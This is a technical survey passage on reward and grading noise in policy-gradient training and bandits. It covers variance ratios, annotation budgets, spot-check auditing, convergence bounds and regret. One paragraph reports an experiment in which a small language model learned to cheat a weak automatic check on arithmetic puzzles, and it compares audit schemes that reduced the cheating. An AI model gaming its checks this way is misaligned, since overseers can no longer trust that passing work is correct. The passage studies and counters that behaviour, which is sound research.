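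In continuous control, the gradient's relative noise can increase near the optimum even without reward errors. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, define the noise-to-signal ratio as the gradient variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. They compute it exactly for linear systems whose actions come from a normal distribution around a linear function of the state. In a one-step system, once the policy's variance is comparatively small, the ratio grows in proportion to the variance of the starting state divided by the variance of the policy, so halving the policy's standard deviation quadruples the ratio. The optimal policy in these systems has no randomness, so training moves the policy toward the region where the ratio is highest.

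The cause here is a growing score, rather than a shrinking gradient as in the two-choice example. The score of a normal distribution is the deviation from the mean divided by the variance, so its typical size grows without limit as the distribution narrows. Han and Yang note that an exact baseline can cancel the resulting growth in variance, but a baseline with a remaining error cannot. A zero-mean reward error has the same effect as an error in the baseline. For n action coordinates with standard deviation s, it adds σ²n/s² to the variance of the gradient with respect to the mean action, even with a perfect baseline.

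Long trajectories can make the ratio worse. In four two-dimensional systems, Han and Yang find that as the number of steps grows, the variance stays bounded if the controlled system is stable, rises roughly as a power of the number of steps if it is at the boundary of stability, and rises exponentially if it is unstable.

Earlier work added evaluation noise explicitly. Roberts and Tedrake, in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study weight perturbation, which shifts all N parameters by a random vector, measures the change in cost and moves along that vector in proportion to the improvement. With normally distributed shifts this is a form of REINFORCE. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean square of the update's component along the true gradient, divided by the mean square of the component perpendicular to it. The result is

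SNR = (φ + 3) / ((N − 1)(φ + 1)), φ = ((J − b)² + σ²) / (s² ‖∇J‖²),

where J is the expected cost, b the baseline, σ² the variance of the evaluation noise and s the standard deviation of the shifts. The baseline's error and the evaluation noise again enter as a sum of squares, so the best baseline is the expected cost and noise remains when it is used.

With exact evaluation and the best baseline, the ratio is 3/(N − 1), and with extreme noise it falls to 1/(N − 1). This threefold drop understates the harm from noise, because the measure squares the component along the gradient and so counts a step in the wrong direction as signal. Roberts and Tedrake point out that a random walk, which learns nothing, also has a ratio of 1/(N − 1). Han and Yang's ratio has no such upper limit. For noisy evaluations, the formula suggests making larger shifts so that the differences in cost stand out, but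 very large shifts no longer measure the local gradient.

For language models, *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives a signal-to-noise ratio for GRPO that increases with the number of responses per prompt and depends on the model's success rate. This ratio accounts only for the randomness of sampling responses, so errors in the grades add noise that it does not include.

### Better rewards or more samples

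With a fixed budget, a trainer can buy a few accurate rewards or many noisy ones. Timor and colleagues let c be the cost of the reward annotations for one trajectory and σ²(c) the noise variance at that price. A budget B then covers B/c trajectories. Substituting this for K in their bound gives a noise term proportional to

Φ(c) = c σ²(c),

so the best price is the one that minimises Φ. They work through three cost curves.

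The first is a power law, σ²(c) = A c^(−k), for which Φ is A c^(1−k). If k is above 1, variance falls proportionally faster than the price rises, so the trainer should buy the most accurate annotations available. If k is below 1, the cheapest annotations are best. If k is 1, the price makes no difference. Averaging independent ratings has k = 1, since twice as many ratings cost twice as much and halve the variance.

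In the second case, the noise variance falls linearly from σ₀² at a price near zero to zero at a price c_max. Φ is then a parabola that peaks at c_max/2 and is lowest at the two ends, so moderately accurate annotations are the worst choice. In the third case, σ²(c) = σ_floor² + A/c, so the variance stays above σ_floor² at any price. Φ is then σ_floor² c + A, which increases with c, so the cheapest annotations are best.

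Timor and colleagues' corollary minimises only the bound on the variance that noise adds. More expensive annotations also mean fewer trajectories, which raises the sampling variance, and Φ does not include this. With V0 added, the quantity to minimise is c(V0 + Vnoise(c)). The cheapest annotations are then the best choice in both ties, at k = 1 and between the two ends of the parabola. But this calculation assumes that generating trajectories costs nothing. In language-model training, generating a long response can cost more than grading it, which shifts the best choice back toward more accurate annotations.

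### How many ratings per output

Both effects can be included when accuracy comes from averaging several independent ratings of the same output. Let generating an output cost g and each rating cost a. With m ratings per output, the noise variance is Vnoise/m, and a budget B pays for B/(g + am) outputs. The variance of the averaged gradient is

(V0 + Vnoise/m)(g + am) / B.

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m, namely a V0 m and g Vnoise/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of ratings is

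m* = √( g Vnoise / (a V0) ).

More ratings pay off when outputs are expensive, ratings are cheap, the noise is large or the baseline is good. In the two-choice example with errors of ±1 and no baseline, Vnoise/V0 is 4. If an output costs 4 units and a rating 1 unit, m* is √16 = 4. A budget of 1,000 units gives:

| Ratings per output | Outputs | Variance per output | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
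| 1 | 200 | 0.3125 | 0.00156 |
| 2 | 167 | 0.1875 | 0.00113 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.1250 | 0.00100 |
| 10 | 71 | 0.0875 | 0.00123 |

Four ratings reduce the variance by 36% compared with one. The minimum is flat, and two ratings give most of that reduction, so rough estimates of Vnoise and V0 are enough.

If generating new outputs requires no resources, m* is zero, which in practice means one rating per output. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) similarly concludes that, when a fixed number of responses is divided among prompts and additional prompts require no resources, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance.

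The same square root appears when an evaluator combines a cheap judge with an expensive one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates scores from a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, against labels from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The best share of outputs to label is the square root of the cost ratio times the square root of a variance ratio, √0.064 × √0.45, or about 17%. In the experiments, labelling only 5% still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Although this result comes from evaluation rather than training, it also suggests that missing the optimum by a factor of three can be acceptable.

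The formula for m* assumes that ratings of one output have independent errors, but three ratings from one person all reflect that person's taste. If a fraction ρ of the noise variance is common to all ratings of an output, averaging reduces only the remaining 1 − ρ, and the common part is added to V0 in the formula. With ρ = 0.5, the best number of ratings per output in the example falls from 4 to about 1.6.

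When a trainer collects ratings once and reuses them, they carry an error that further training does not average out. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation models whose reward depends on which of several people's answers the trainer draws. Replacing that one answer with the average over all respondents keeps the expected update the same and, for a given scaling of the rewards, never increases the update's variance. However, the average of a few respondents still differs from what a larger population would say, and in a fixed dataset that difference is the same at every training step.

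*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) models each grade as a true value plus noise whose variance differs between responses, and distributes a fixed number of judge queries among them. For a policy gradient, the variance is lowest when the number of ratings for an output is proportional to its noise standard deviation times the length of its score vector. Using the grades to choose which outputs to re-rate can bias the gradient. Suppose, in the example with errors of ±1, that the trainer re-rates only outputs with a grade below −0.5 and averages the two grades. Only B can receive such a grade, so its average reward rises from 0 to 0.25 while A's stays at 1. The expected gradient drops from 0.25 to 0.1875.

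### Grading only some of the outputs

When ratings are expensive, m* can be below one, but grading every output once is still best. An ungraded output costs g and contributes nothing, so the trainer would do better to generate fewer outputs. Random spot-checks make sense if the outputs exist anyway or if a cheaper grade is available for the rest.

In the basic version, the trainer grades a random share q of the outputs, divides their advantages by q and sets all other advantages to zero. This is inverse-probability weighting. As with the rewards earlier, dividing by q keeps the average right, so the estimate is unbiased. But squaring gives 1/q² with probability q, so the second moment (the mean squared length of the estimate) grows by a factor of 1/q. If V is the gradient variance with every output graded, the share of the sample that remains is

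q V / (V + (1 − q) ‖∇J‖²).

When V is much larger than the squared gradient, as is usual for language models, this is very close to q, so grading a tenth of the outputs leaves about a tenth of the samples. In the two-choice example with errors of ±1 and no baseline, it leaves 8.5%. The weighting therefore recovers nothing from the ungraded outputs, and training on the graded ones alone would do at least as well.

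Dividing the advantage by q and dividing the reward by q both leave the gradient unbiased, but they give different variances. If the trainer divides the reward, as in the spot-checks described at the outset, and then subtracts a baseline b for every output, each ungraded output gets an advantage of −b. With exact grades, a baseline of 0.5 and q = 0.1, the variance in the example is 0.5625 when the trainer divides the advantage and 1.125 when it divides the reward.

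A cheap grader for all outputs can reduce the cost considerably. If f(y) is the cheap grade, the trainer uses

f(y) + (R − f(y))/q

for spot-checked outputs and f(y) for the rest. On average this equals R, however bad f is. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this construction to estimate an agent's success rate from a few human labels, and shows that it is unbiased even if the model that predicts the labels is wrong. The conditions are that the evaluator knows the audit probabilities, fixes them beforehand and draws the audits independently, and that no episode's own label goes into its prediction.

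The weighting now inflates only the cheap grader's mistakes. With exact spot-checks, a baseline of 0.5 and q = 0.1 as before, if the cheap grader marks 10% of A's and 10% of B's incorrectly, the variance is 0.225, compared with 0.5625 without the cheap grader. The spot-checks turn the cheap grader's fixed errors into zero-mean noise, so the errors no longer bias the expected gradient, but the learner needs more samples to average them out.

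This works only if every output has some chance of being checked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the weighting to answers that a verifier wrongly accepted, and its proof requires a positive audit probability for every accepted answer. The trainer can still check some outputs more often than others. Variance is lowest when the probability of checking an output is proportional to the typical size of the cheap grader's error on it and, for a policy gradient, also to the length of its score. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) similarly directs expert labels to the cases where the cheap proxy leaves the reward most uncertain. If the cheap grader is unreliable on an identifiable tenth of outputs and perfect on the rest, checking that tenth removes all the added variance, while checking a random tenth leaves most of it. *Designing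 Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that uniform checking can be worse by a factor of about one over the audit rate. It also keeps a minimum checking probability for every case, which protects against a wrong guess about where the errors are.

One training experiment illustrates this variance. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a weak automatic check, which the model had learned to cheat. A strong check covered a fraction *q* = 0.28 of the answers that passed the weak one. If a passing answer earns *a* and a caught cheat should earn *c*, inverse-probability weighting gives the caught cheat *a* + (*c* − *a*)/*q*. In this experiment, the formula gave a reward of −5.94 to an answer that should have earned −0.8.

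This weighting reduced cheating, but the models ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower in accuracy on new problems than with an audit rule that checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first. That comparison does not isolate the effect of variance, because weighting single rewards is unbiased only when the trainer does not divide by the group's standard deviation. A second correction, which rescales the advantages of whole audited groups, matches a full audit on average with or without that division. It still finished 8.0 to 11.5 points behind the same rule, while a full audit stayed within about two points of it. Since the correction and the full audit have the same expected update on a given batch, their difference in accuracy must come from the randomness of the audits. This result comes from three runs of one small model. On a second task, programming, Li and colleagues found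 that the group correction came close to their own rule.

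## How the extra variance slows convergence

Extra gradient variance forces the learner to take smaller steps, so it needs more steps to converge. A standard bound from optimisation theory gives the increase. For softmax policies, this bound overstates the slowdown late in a run, because the gradient noise shrinks as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. The bound also doesn't rule out settling on a bad option.

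### A bound for smooth objectives

An objective is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. L limits the curvature of J, so an update from θ to θ + αĝ, where α is the step size, changes J by at least

J(θ + αĝ) − J(θ) ≥ α ĝ·∇J − (Lα²/2) ‖ĝ‖².

Now average over the sampled outputs and their errors. Because ĝ is unbiased, the first term averages α‖∇J‖². The mean squared length of ĝ is ‖∇J‖² plus the gradient variance, which is at most some number V. If α is at most 1/L, the expected improvement is therefore at least

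(α/2) ‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2) V.

The first term is the progress from a step, and the second is how much noise reduces that progress. Progress is proportional to the step size and the reduction is proportional to its square, so noise cancels a smaller fraction of the progress when steps are small.

Over T steps, the total improvement cannot exceed D, the difference between the highest possible value of J and its starting value. Summing over the steps and rearranging gives

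average of E‖∇J‖² ≤ 2D/(αT) + LαV.

The first term shrinks as the run gets longer, but the second does not depend on T, so with a constant step size the bound never falls below this noise floor.

For a run of known length, the best step size makes the two terms equal. It is √(2D/(LVT)), and the bound becomes 2√(2DLV/T). To bring the average squared gradient down to a target δ, the learner needs

T = 8DLV/δ² steps of size α = δ/(2LV).

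The number of steps is proportional to V. If noise doubles the gradient variance, the bound requires twice as many steps, each half as large.

In the two-choice example, a learner that starts at θ = 0 has D = 0.5, and L is about 0.096. V has to cover every policy that the learner might pass through, so it is the largest variance at any θ. Without a baseline and with a target of δ = 0.01, the numbers are:

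| Rewards | V | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.105 | 0.49 | 406 |
| Errors of ±1 | 0.326 | 0.16 | 1,256 |

If the step size stayed at 0.49 with the noisy rewards, the noise floor would be 0.0155, and the bound would stay above the target however long the run lasted.

Averaging K samples in each update divides V by K, so the learner can take steps K times as large and needs only 1/K as many, which leaves the total number of samples unchanged. The step size can grow this way only until it reaches 1/L, which happens at about 65 samples per update in the noisy case above, and larger batches mostly waste samples.

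Since δ is a squared length, the gradient's length shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/4). *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) credits this rate to Ghadimi and Lan (2013) and cites a later proof that no method can improve on it without further assumptions.

### Shrinking steps and stationary points

A trainer can remove the noise floor by making the steps smaller over time. With step size α_t at step t, the same derivation shows that the smallest expected squared gradient during the run is at most

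(2D + LV Σα_t²) / Σα_t.

Robbins and Monro gave the classic conditions on such a schedule in 1951. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the learner can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the accumulated noise stays limited. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions but are slow, since a million of them add up to only about 14, compared with about 2,000 for steps of 1/√t. The 1/√t steps narrowly violate the second condition, because the sum of their squares grows like log T, but the bound still falls to zero, roughly as log T/√T. The Robbins–Monro conditions add a guarantee that the gradient goes to zero in each individual run, with probability one.

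However, a policy can have a zero gradient and still be bad. In the two-choice example, the gradient is π(A) π(B), which is zero when the learner is certain of either option. At π(A) = 0.01 the squared gradient is about 0.0001, a hundredth of the target in the table, even though the learner chooses the worse option 99 times in 100. Mei and colleagues call convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, an extremely weak guarantee for bandits, because every policy that always picks the same option is a stationary point.

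### Why a constant step can work for softmax policies

The bound treats the curvature L and the variance V as constants. For a softmax policy, both shrink as the policy becomes certain.

Without a baseline and with errors of variance σ², the mean squared estimate in the two-choice example is

E[ĝ²] = π(A) π(B) (π(B) + σ²),

which is at most 1 + σ² times the gradient. The reward noise fades along with the gradient because large scores belong only to options that the learner rarely draws.

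A constant step size α can still improve the policy on average, even though the noise grows relative to the squared gradient as the policy becomes certain, which alone would rule out a constant step (see the previous section). The expected loss from noise is proportional to the curvature times the mean squared gradient estimate. The curvature is at most the gradient, and the mean squared estimate shrinks in proportion to the gradient, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as the squared gradient, as does progress. Ignoring the change in curvature within a single step, progress exceeds the loss at every policy if α is below 2/(1 + σ²), which is 1 for errors of ±1.

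Mei and colleagues prove this for any number of options k, with one softmax parameter for each. They assume that all observed rewards lie between −R and R and that no two options have the same mean reward. Writing Δ for the smallest difference between any two mean rewards, they show that

E‖ĝ‖² ≤ (8 R³ k^(3/2) / Δ²) ‖∇J‖.

This is a strong growth condition, which requires the estimate to become small whenever the true gradient does. An earlier result shows that the curvature is at most three times the length of the gradient, and a further lemma limits how much the curvature can change during one step. Together, these results imply that with a constant step size of Δ²/(40 k^(3/2) R³), the expected reward rises at every step until the gradient vanishes, and the average squared gradient falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

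They also show, in a proof they later corrected, that the policy converges to the best option with probability one. Its expected shortfall in reward after t steps is at most C/t. The constant C can be enormous, because it depends on the lowest probability the learner ever gives the best option. For some problems, the shortfall stays above 90% of the gap for a time inversely proportional to the best option's starting probability.

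Their simulations show such plateaus. They used ten options, normally distributed reward noise with a standard deviation of 1, and starting probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 for the best option. The learner found the best option only after a long period with little progress. Subtracting the average past reward as a baseline made the plateaus worse. The learner was mostly drawing a mediocre option, so the baseline was close to that option's reward. When the learner occasionally drew the best option, its advantage was therefore small, and its probability rose less than it would have without a baseline.

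Reward errors affect this guarantee through R, which must cover the observed rewards, not just the true ones. If errors widen the range from ±1 to ±2, the permitted step size falls by a factor of eight. That is a cautious worst case, and the two-choice calculation suggests a milder dependence, on 1 + σ². The bigger practical problem is that the trainer must know Δ, the smallest difference between the unknown mean rewards.

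In *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) prove that the growth condition's dependence on Δ is unavoidable, and propose a step-size schedule that does not use Δ. The step size shrinks exponentially over the run, and the trainer needs to know only the run's length. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward is the larger of 1/ε and σ²/ε³, where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimate. Once the σ²/ε³ term dominates, halving ε takes eight times as many steps. If the first step size is small enough for the growth condition to take effect, the number of steps falls to about 1/ε. On ten-option problems, their schedule performed comparably to methods that were given the true rewards to set their step sizes. The constant step size of Mei and colleagues did poorly when Δ was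 small, because the step size was then tiny.

### Large steps and bad luck

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the softmax bandit learner eventually converges to the best option with probability one for any constant step size, again assuming bounded rewards and no ties.

The first part of the proof shows that the learner can't keep drawing only one option forever. Suppose it keeps drawing an option that pays 1. Each update raises that option's parameter by α times the combined probability of the others, so the updates shrink, and after t draws the others still have a combined probability of order 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so the learner must eventually draw another option. In the two-action learner that Williams described, by contrast, each reward shrinks the other action's probability by a constant factor. Those probabilities have a finite sum, so that learner can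 settle permanently on the worse action.

The second part compares the total expected change in the options' parameters with the total random change. When the learner draws at least two options infinitely often, the expected change eventually outgrows the random change, and the learner comes to favor the better option.

Eventual convergence can take a very long time. The paper's simulation has four options with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For this problem, the formula of Mei and colleagues limits the step size to about 0.00007. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs came within a millionth of the best reward. With a step size of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it after a million steps, and with 1,000, three were.

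Suppose the learner has a step size of 1,000 and equal starting probabilities, and it first draws the second-best option and observes a reward of 0.05. The update raises that option's parameter by 37.5 and lowers the others by 12.5, so each of the others now has a probability of about e^(−50). The learner will eventually draw one of them again, but not within any practical run.

Reward noise can cause the same accident at smaller step sizes. In the two-choice example with errors of ±1 and no baseline, a quarter of first updates go the wrong way and lower θ by half the step size. With a step size of 10, θ falls to −5, and the learner then picks A about once in 150 draws. With a step size of 20, it picks A about once in 22,000. The expected update is correct in both cases, but a finite run may be too short for the errors to average out. Large steps can also lose more reward during learning,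 and *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds that loss only for steps that are small relative to the gaps in mean reward.

These results are for bandits with a separate parameter for each option. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extends them to policies whose options share parameters through fixed features, provided that the features meet certain conditions, one of which is that some weighted sum of the features ranks the options in the same order as their rewards. In one of the paper's examples, four options have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features each, and the learner always reaches the best option. Swapping the features of the two middle options breaks the condition, and the learner then never reaches the best option from some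 starting points, even with exact gradients, so removing the reward noise would not help. Neural networks also share parameters between outputs, so the guarantee for separate parameters does not carry over to them.

### Noise that helps a policy leave a bad option

Once a softmax policy is nearly certain of a bad option, the usual estimator provides almost no gradient and almost no noise. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) change the estimator so that the noise remains. The usual update changes the parameters of all the options, while theirs adds the whole advantage R − b to the parameter of the drawn option and leaves the others alone. If b is exactly the policy's average reward, both estimators have the same mean, because the part theirs omits averages to the mean advantage times a constant vector, and the mean advantage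 is zero.

When the policy is certain of an option, the usual estimator has zero variance, while the alternate one keeps the full variance of that option's reward. With the alternate estimator, the option's parameter then follows a random walk until the other options become likely enough to be drawn again.

Garg and colleagues tested this on three options with mean rewards of 0, 0 and 1. They gave one of the bad options a starting parameter of 10 and the others 0, so the best option had a probability of about 0.00005. With normally distributed reward noise of standard deviation 1, the alternate estimator reached a good policy within 1,000 steps, while the usual estimator and even the exact gradient made no progress. This fits a rough calculation that, with a step size of 1, a random walk covers a distance of 10 in about 100 steps. Without the reward noise, none of the methods escaped the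 bad starting policy, which is good evidence that the noise caused the alternate estimator's escape.

This benefit has limits. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise and therefore the random walk. The alternate estimator, unlike the usual one, is also biased unless the baseline is exactly right. A baseline that is too high pushes the policy toward more even probabilities and helps it escape, while one that is too low does the opposite. In the experiments, a low baseline made the alternate estimator worse than the usual one even when the policy started with equal probabilities. In control tasks where the experimenters swapped the left and right actions halfway through, the alternate estimator recovered better, but Garg and colleagues attribute this mainly to the outdated baseline rather than to reward noise.

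The same group also observed that softmax policies can learn with step sizes as large as 2^14, and a later paper, *Small steps no more*, cites this as part of its motivation for studying arbitrary step sizes. Neither line of work implies that a trainer should add noise to the rewards, and with the usual estimator, such noise is weakest where the policy is stuck.

### Noise with infinite variance

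Every rate so far assumes finite variance or, more strictly, bounded rewards. But an error can have mean zero and infinite variance. Suppose positive and negative errors are equally likely, and the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5). The expected gradient is still correct, but V is infinite, so the bound for smooth objectives is useless.

Single errors then dominate the run. Among 1,000 normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is usually a little over 3. With the heavy-tailed errors just described, it is typically around 100. At a step size of 0.1, one such error can move θ by 5 while the policy is still near 50/50, which is enough to reduce the probability of choosing A to about 1 in 150.

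Researchers describe such noise by a power p, between 1 and 2, for which the average of |error|^p is finite. According to *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), the accepted view had been that plain stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient ascent applied to a loss instead of a reward, breaks down when this average is finite only for p below 2. Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, show that it still converges to a stationary point, but slowly. To reach a gradient of length ε, it needs on the order of ε^(−2p/(p−1)) steps, and no fixed schedule of constant or shrinking step sizes does better. *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* studies the same question for plain descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients.

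The best possible rate for general smooth objectives is somewhat faster. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* gives it as a gradient length of order T^((1−p)/(3p−2)). Under the two rates, halving the target gradient length increases the number of steps as follows.

| p | Plain gradient descent | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (finite variance) | 16 times | 16 times |
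| 1.5 | 64 times | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times | 256 times |

Methods that reach the faster rate do so by limiting the influence of single large gradients. Clipping is the most common way, as *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) notes. Another is normalisation, which divides each update by its length. *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (2024) shows that normalised descent needs the same order of steps as plain descent, even when the problem's constants are unknown. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) credits Liu and Zhou (2025) with reaching the optimal rate by combining normalisation with batches and momentum.

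However, normalising single estimates makes them biased. Suppose that in the two-choice example the grader marks B correctly, but marks A 1.5 too low nine times in ten and 13.5 too high otherwise. A's average reward is still 1, but its observed reward is usually −0.5. If all nonzero updates have the same length, the learner moves toward B on average. Averaging over a batch before normalising reduces this problem.

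Whether heavy tails matter in practice depends on the source of the rewards. A grade on a fixed scale has finite variance because it is bounded, but an unbounded payoff such as a financial return may not. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* describes the distribution of gradient noise in neural networks as still under debate, and cites work that rejects heavy power-law tails for the noise from small batches.

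Less theory exists for heavy-tailed rewards in reinforcement learning. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) noted that recent convergence results for policy gradients had assumed exact or bounded rewards. The paper also shows that temporal difference learning, which many policy-gradient systems use to estimate baselines, can fail when rewards have infinite variance. It fixes this with a clipping threshold that changes during training. The softmax bandit results above also assume bounded rewards, so their guarantee of reaching the best option does not cover heavy-tailed noise.

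## Regret in bandits and its dependence on the noise level

A learner that acts while it learns pays for its mistakes. An advertising program loses clicks each time it shows the weaker of two advertisements, even if it later settles on the stronger one. Regret measures this loss. In a bandit with K options, write Δ_a for the gap of option a, the difference in mean reward between the best option and a. Over T rounds, the regret is

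Σ Δ_a × (expected number of draws of a).

Reward noise raises regret because the learner has to draw inferior options more often before it can rule them out. In this section, σ² is the variance of a single option's observed reward, including both randomness in the payoff and any grading error.

### Telling two options apart

The average of n independent rewards has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the learner draws each of two options n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For this to be half the gap Δ, n must be 8σ²/Δ². With a gap of 0.1, that is 800 draws of each option at σ = 1 and 3,200 at σ = 2. Each draw of the worse option adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is of order σ²/Δ. Halving the gap quadruples the number of draws but halves the regret from each, so the total regret doubles.

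A learner needs to be more certain which option is better before committing to it for a longer run. If the errors are normally distributed, the worse option has the higher average after n draws of each option with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/(4σ²)). Committing to the worse option then loses up to ΔT. To stop this expected loss from growing with T, the probability of a mistake has to fall as 1/T, which takes n = 4σ² log T/Δ² draws of each option.

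A learner that keeps adapting needs only half as many draws of the worse option. It draws the better option most of the time, so its estimate of that option's mean is almost exact, and only the worse option's average is still noisy. After n draws of the worse option, the variance of the estimated difference is therefore σ²/n instead of 2σ²/n, and 2σ² log T/Δ² such draws are enough.

### Two benchmarks for regret

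Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, showed that no consistently good method can improve on this number in the long run. For normally distributed rewards, the regret on a fixed problem grows at least as fast as

Σ (2σ²/Δ_a) log T,

where the sum runs over the inferior options. "Consistently good" means that on every problem the regret grows more slowly than any power of T. Without this condition, a learner that always picks A would have zero regret whenever A happened to be best. The formula gives the leading term for long runs, so the regret at a particular T can be somewhat lower or higher.

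The other benchmark fixes T and asks for the regret on the hardest problem. A large gap is easy to detect, and a tiny gap costs little even if the learner never detects it. The hardest gap is the one that the learner can only just detect by the end of the run, which is of order σ√(K/T). Losing that much in a constant fraction of T rounds gives a regret of order

σ√(KT).

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020) prove in their textbook *Bandit Algorithms* that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. For two options and a million rounds, the benchmarks are:

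| Noise σ | Fixed gap of 0.1 | Worst case, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 1,105 | 2,828 |

Doubling the noise standard deviation σ quadruples the regret at a fixed gap Δ but only doubles the worst-case regret. The gap with the highest regret also doubles, from about 0.0014 to 0.0028, so σ²/Δ at that gap grows in proportion to σ.

### Methods that use the noise level

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods come close to the logarithmic benchmark. In round t, the learner computes an index for every option,

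average reward + √(2σ² log t / n),

where n is the number of times it has drawn that option, and then draws the option with the highest index. The added term is large for options with few draws, so the learner keeps returning to them. An inferior option drops out of contention when its added term falls below its gap. This takes about 2σ² log T/Δ² draws, the same number as in the benchmark.

The index contains σ, which the user has to supply. If the user enters a value s instead, an inferior option gets about 2s² log T/Δ² draws. Entering 2 when the true σ is 1 therefore raises the regret from about 276 to about 1,105.

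Setting the noise level s below its true value σ is worse. Suppose A is the better option. If the error in its first reward is below about −s√(2 log T), the learner will not try A again during the run. For normal errors, this happens with probability of roughly T^(−s²/σ²), and the loss is then about ΔT. The regret therefore grows at least roughly as T^(1−s²/σ²). With s = 1 and σ = 2, that is T^0.75 instead of log T.

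*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1, which is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and uses s = 1. This avoids the danger because such rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. But if the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, UCB1 draws inferior options about 100 times as often as necessary.

Variance-aware methods estimate the noise from the rewards instead. UCB-V, from *Exploration–exploitation Tradeoff Using Variance Estimates in Multi-armed Bandits* by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), uses the index

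average reward + √(2V log t / n) + 3b log t / n,

where V is the option's sample variance and b is the width of the reward range. Its regret is of order Σ (σ_a²/Δ_a + b) log T, so options with little noise cost little. The last term of the index guards against a misleading sample variance. For example, an option that pays 1 once in 100 draws will usually pay 0 in each of its first ten. Its average and sample variance are then both 0, and without the last term the learner might never draw it again.

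For normally distributed rewards, not knowing σ adds little regret in the long run. *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances* (Cowan, Honda and Katehakis, 2018) gives a method that reaches the benchmark for this case, Σ 2Δ_a log T / log(1 + Δ_a²/σ²). With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 1, the benchmark is about 278, compared with 276 when σ is known.

### Policy gradient with two options

Policy gradient keeps no averages and computes no confidence bounds. Its basic form has one setting, the step size α, and the regret depends on how α compares with the gap. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) analyze this dependence for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each option, no baseline and rewards between −1 and 1.

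Let p be the probability of the better option, A. The expected loss in a round is Δ(1 − p), which they split using

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

The p(1 − p) part of the regret is proportional to the expected gradient. Each round raises A's parameter by αΔp(1 − p) on average, so this part adds up to the expected rise in the parameter divided by α. The parameter rises only logarithmically because the updates shrink as the policy becomes certain, so this part is of order log T for any constant step size.

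The (1 − p)² part is large when A is unlikely. Baudry and colleagues call it the failure regret and bound it by following the ratio x = (1 − p)/p. On average, x changes in each round by at most

−2α(1 − p)² (Δ − αC),

where C is slightly above 1 for small steps. The gap pulls x down, and the randomness of the rewards pushes it up in proportion to α². If αC is below Δ, x falls on average. Since x starts at 1 and cannot become negative, the sum of (1 − p)² over the whole run is at most 1/(2α(Δ − αC)). Putting both parts together, the regret is at most

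log(1 + 4αΔT)/(2α) + Δ/(2α(Δ − αC)).

Suppose that A pays +1 or −1 with a mean of 0.1 and B always pays 0, so A's noise has a standard deviation close to 1. For a million rounds, the results give:

| Step size | Regret |
|---|---|
| 0.0037 | at most 1,122 |
| 0.01 | at most 470 |
| 0.05 | at most 120 |
| 0.2 | grows at least roughly as √T |

The last row comes from a lower bound, which shows that on this problem the regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1−0.1003/α) when α is above about 0.1003. The proof constructs an unlucky start in which A returns −1 often enough to push its probability below 1/(2T). The learner then has a better than even chance of never drawing A again during the run. Such starts are rare, but each one adds about ΔT to the regret, and with large steps a short run of −1 rewards is enough to produce one. The experiments of Baudry and colleagues are consistent with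 this. Most runs either converged at a rate of 1/t or kept drawing the best option too rarely until the end.

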